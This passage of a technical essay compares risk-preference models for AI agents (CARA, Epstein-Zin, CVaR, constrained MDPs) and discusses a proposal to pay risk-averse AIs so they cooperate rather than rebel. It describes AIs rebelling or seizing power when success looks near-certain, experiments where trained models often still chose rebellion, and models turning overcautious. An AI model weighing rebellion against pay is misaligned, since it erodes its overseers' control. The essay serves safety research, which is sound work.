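Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for preferring constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to constant relative risk aversion, the kind that γ measures. First, utility under CARA is always bounded, so no prize is large enough to outweigh a modest payment that is more likely to arrive. Second, the AI does not become bolder as it gets richer. Third, trainers can reward the right choices without knowing what the AI owns or expects to receive, because independent risks elsewhere do not affect its choices. Fourth, a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon CARA, because it satisfies the axioms of expected utility and an agent with CARA that rejects each of several independent gambles also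 rejects all of them together.

The first reason is weaker against the values of γ that economists use, because power utility is also bounded above when γ exceeds 1, but the second is a real difference. The next table gives the payment needed in the same example if the AI keeps its existing wealth whatever happens. An Epstein-Zin agent's value is proportional to its wealth, so γ applies directly to this one-time gamble.

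| Existing wealth | CARA, α = 0.01 | Epstein-Zin, γ = 2 | Epstein-Zin, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $394 | $5,000 | $55 |
| $10,000 | $394 | $500,000 | $5,500 |
| $1 million | $394 | $50 million | $548,000 |

An Epstein-Zin agent accepts larger absolute risks as it grows richer, so its principal would have to keep raising the payment.

For managing a compute budget, the same property can be an advantage. With α at 0.1, a CARA agent values the earlier reserve, worth 120 or 90 units, at 96.4, the same as an Epstein-Zin agent with γ = 10. If the reserve is ten times larger, the Epstein-Zin agent values it at 964 and the CARA agent at 907, close to the worst case of 900. A principal with many similar small jobs probably wants the Epstein-Zin agent's attitude. A CARA agent that refuses one favourable coin toss would also refuse a hundred of them, although many principals would want it to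 accept.

An AI can have both objectives if they apply to different resources. Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be cautious with its own resources, and suggest designing its pay so that it takes whatever risks its principal wants with the principal's money. Employers do this with hedge fund traders. An AI could therefore have CARA preferences over its wages and manage a principal's compute according to the Epstein-Zin formula.

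### Discounting without smoothing

In Thornley and MacAskill's training proposal, the AI's wealth is

w = A + P₁ + ηP₂ + η²P₃ + …,

where A is its initial net worth, P₁, P₂ and so on are payments, and η is a discount factor. The payments are simply added up after discounting. With η at 0.95, an agent is indifferent between 100 units now, 105.3 next period, and 50 now followed by 52.6. It has no separate attitude to smoothing over time, which amounts to an infinite ψ.

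Suppose this agent uses the formula to divide 100 units of compute between two periods. If each unit it saves will do the work of 1.5 units in the second period, it saves all 100. If saved units only hold their value, it uses all 100 in the first period. A network monitor with this objective would leave the network unwatched in one of the two periods.

The assumption is more reasonable for money than for compute. Someone who can borrow and save freely at the discount rate can turn any stream of payments into any other with the same discounted total, but an agent often cannot borrow or store compute.

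In exchange, CARA has no timing premium when the agent always measures wealth from the same starting date, because only the probabilities of different totals then matter. It is also easier to train an agent on than the Epstein-Zin formula. Each payment raises utility by some amount, and these increases add up to the final utility, so ordinary rewards can express it. Thornley and MacAskill derive a payment rule that makes each increase proportional to the discounted reward the agent already gets in training, so maximising reward also maximises the desired utility.

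Discounting can make an agent's choices inconsistent over time if it measures its wealth afresh at each date. Suppose α is 0.01, the discount rate is 10% a year, and in ten years the agent will choose between a certain $70 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. Today, a dollar received in ten years adds only 39 cents to its wealth, so the stakes look small. The agent therefore values the gamble at about $81 payable then, and prefers it to the $70. When the date arrives, it values the gamble at $57 and takes the $70. Measuring wealth from the first step, as the payment rule does, prevents this reversal, but the agent then becomes less averse to a gamble of a given dollar size as time passes. The risk-sensitive preferences discussed earlier use the same exponential function but avoid the problem by applying it one period at a time.

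### Objections to the proposal

An AI sure of receiving $800 would still rebel if its chance of success were above about 99.97%, and a very powerful AI might be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit. They hope weaker AIs, which could be paid to reveal their goals and do safety research, would help developers align the powerful ones.

An AI can also be too cautious. With a much higher α, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. At an α of 0.01, it cooperates. It can also be made to cooperate at a lower α, but the payments rise in inverse proportion to α, to about $3.94 million when α is 0.000001.

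A harder objection is that an AI strongly averse to catastrophe might seize power to prevent one. The reply is that such an AI gains almost as much from making a catastrophe slightly less bad as from preventing it. In one example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the AI cooperates and 10% if it rebels. The AI still cooperates because payment would let it soften slightly more than half of the catastrophes it faces.

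This reply depends on the AI being paid in time. If an instruction raised a tiny risk of catastrophe a thousandfold, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its payment even in a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

### Experiments on trained risk aversion

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how the AI behaves when the stakes are enormous. To test whether risk aversion carries over, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then offered it choices between cooperating and rebelling at astronomical stakes (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026).

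| Training method | Rate of choosing to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Copying worked answers | about 70% |
| Copying worked answers, including some exact ties | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But the best versions still failed to cooperate about three times in ten, which the researchers consider too often for a reliable failsafe.

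Models that learn from worked gambles may be recognising the question's format. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tested this by training four Qwen and Gemma models on a written description of a risk-averse character, without any gambles in the test format. It then changed how the choices were presented, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words or requiring the model to act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked gambles. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better.

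Some models became too cautious in general instead of learning the intended level of caution. The largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to detect this. The two Gemma models' training also transferred strongly to gambles over GPU-hours, the closest of these tests to a compute budget. A typical question offered a single choice, with no later periods, between an almost certain loss of 12 GPU-hours and a gamble with an 84% chance of gaining 75 and a 16% chance of losing 84.

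Training can also aim for constant relative risk aversion, the type of risk aversion used in the Epstein-Zin formula. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that training moved models towards this target, and that learning from pairs of answers worked better than copying examples.

All three studies test risk aversion, but none tests whether a developer can change it without also changing the attitude to time. One result suggests this might be difficult. After character training, all four models showed a greater preference for immediate rewards, although the description concerned only risk and resources. Testing whether the two can be separated would require measuring γ, ψ and β before and after training.

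### Averages over the worst outcomes

CVaR appeals to designers because it is easy to explain. The designer chooses a share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and the agent makes their average as good as possible. CVaR ignores everything outside that share and how outcomes vary within it. In the earlier table, the spot market can leave the agent unable to make the repair, yet it has a better CVaR at 5% than reserved capacity because its worst 5% averages a 3% chance of 5 units with a 2% chance of 150.

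Developers have already used CVaR to train language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to the prompts that lead to the worst answers, and the resulting model earned a higher average reward on those prompts than the alternatives did. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can adjust its caution without retraining. Developers could make an agent's γ adjustable in a similar way. However, these methods are based on the quality of generated text, not on how an agent spends a budget over many periods.

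Over several periods, CVaR can make an agent abandon its plan, as the date-by-date rule can. Suppose a job has a 5% chance of being hard. An easy job leaves the agent with 100 units. If the job is hard, the agent can take a guaranteed 40 units or an even chance of 30 or 60. At the start, the worst 5% of outcomes are those of the hard job, so the agent plans to gamble, because the gamble averages 45 units. Once the job turns out to be hard, the worst 5% of the gamble is 30 units, so the agent takes the 40.

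This problem affects most objectives that depend only on the probabilities of final totals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that, among such risk measures, only the entropic one (the certainty equivalent under CARA) always keeps the agent to its plan. If the measure must also be coherent, which requires that doubling every outcome doubles the measure's value, only the average and the worst case remain. Epstein-Zin preferences keep the agent to its plan because they are not restricted to final totals.

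A designer who wants to keep CVaR has three ways to deal with the inconsistency. One is to make the agent remember the risk level its original plan implies in each situation. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how adding this level to the agent's state allows step-by-step calculation. In the example, the level rises from 5% to 100% when the job is hard, so the agent would maximise the plain average from then on and stop being cautious just after bad luck had reduced its reserve.

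The agent could instead anticipate that it will change its mind. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces this approach to the economist Robert Strotz, who proposed choosing the best present action given what one's future selves will do. The agent then predicts from the start that it will take the 40 units.

The third method is to apply CVaR again at every step, as the Epstein-Zin formula does with its certainty equivalent. This is consistent, but caution accumulates quickly. Suppose a reserve of 100 units has a 5% chance of losing half its value in each of three periods. CVaR at 5%, applied once to the final outcomes, averages the worst 5% of them and gives 46.3 units. Applied at each step, it gives 12.5 units, which is what remains if all three losses occur, a 1 in 8,000 chance. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that such nested measures are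 typically hard to interpret.

Nested CVaR also depends on more than the distribution of final results. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with identical reward distributions and the same ordinary CVaR, 0.41, but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36. An Epstein-Zin agent's timing premium arises for a similar reason.

### Limits on the chance of failure

A constrained Markov decision process separates the goal from the safety requirement. The agent maximises its average reward while keeping a second average, such as the probability of a failure, within a limit. The designer has to define what counts as a failure and set an acceptable probability, but doesn't need to say how bad a failure is, which was the hardest number to choose for an Epstein-Zin agent.

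An agent with a limit on its overall chance of failure gets no penalty for risk within that limit. Suppose 10% of databases are fragile. On a fragile database, a deletion goes wrong 20% of the time, or 5% if the agent first runs a check that uses 5 units. Deletions never go wrong on sound databases. If the limit is 1%, the agent gets the best average result by checking a random two-thirds of fragile databases, which brings its overall chance of failure to exactly 1%.

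*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) shows that a plan is optimal under a constraint if it is the best plan for some penalty per unit of the constrained quantity and meets certain other conditions. In the database example, the penalty is about 33 units per failure (5 divided by the 15-point reduction in risk). The designer's limit therefore implies a value for failure, and the agent uses that value whether the database holds test data or the only copy of a company's accounts.

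Like CVaR, a limit on the average time an agent spends in bad states can produce inconsistent plans. Chong and colleagues analyse an example by Moshe Haviv in which the limit is 12.5%. The agent has an even chance of entering a part of the system it cannot control, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between an option that earns $10 a step and one that earns $20 but involves bad states 10% of the time. From the start, the $20 option would bring the average to 15%, so the agent must plan on the $10 option. But an agent that started at the choice would take the $20 option, because 10% is within the limit.

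Chong and colleagues restore consistency by adjusting the limit as the agent goes along. The risk in the uncontrollable branch uses up part of the overall limit, so the limit at the choice becomes 5%. But they warn that this adjustment can make the limit unreasonably loose in unlikely situations. In the database example, an overall limit of 2% allows a 20% risk when the database is fragile, because fragile databases are rare, so the agent never has to run the check. If the agent instead applied the 2% limit after finding that a database was fragile, neither option would satisfy it. A designer who sets a limit for each situation therefore also has to specify what the agent should do when it cannot comply, such as stop and ask its principal.

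### When a hard limit works better than a preference

Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent controls. A minimum reserve can meet this standard. An agent can always keep 20 units in prepaid credits, but it may be unable to keep the chance of failure below 1%. A limit on probability also depends on the agent's forecasts. If the agent believes that a step has a 0.5% chance of failure when the true chance is 4%, a 1% limit won't stop it from taking that step. A minimum reserve still works when the agent underestimates what it will need, as the models in *BAGEN* often did.

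A hard limit works especially well when a task has a sharp threshold. In the first example, the agent needs 20 units for a repair. It could put 20 units in credits and 80 in the spot market, which would leave it with 140 units or, in the bad case, 24. The average is 136.5, well above the 117 from reserved capacity, and the agent always has enough for the repair. An Epstein-Zin agent with γ = 2 values this combination at 122.3, more than any of the three original options. With γ = 10, it values the combination at only 35 and still prefers to hold everything in credits. A high γ protects the repair by making the agent cautious about every loss, including losses that don't threaten the repair.

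Limits also suit some irreversible actions. A rule that the agent must back up a database before deleting it doesn't require anyone to assign a value to failure. A principal can also check from the agent's records whether it followed the rule, but can't check the risk-aversion parameter γ that way.

If a limit forbids the agent from ever spending its last 20 units, the agent can't use them for the repair they were meant to cover, so the designer has to specify when it may spend them. The threshold may also need to change. If the price of compute doubles, 20 units of budget buy only half the repair, unless the agent holds credits for a fixed amount of work.

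A limit also does not help the agent choose among plans that satisfy it. The agent still needs an objective to decide how to use the other 80 units, which can be the Epstein-Zin formula. Adding a minimum reserve does not make the agent inconsistent if the rule depends only on the agent's current situation. The rule then removes some actions at each step, and the agent can still calculate its best plan by working backwards. A limit on the chance of failure over the whole task does not meet this condition, because what the agent may do now depends on risks in branches that can no longer occur.
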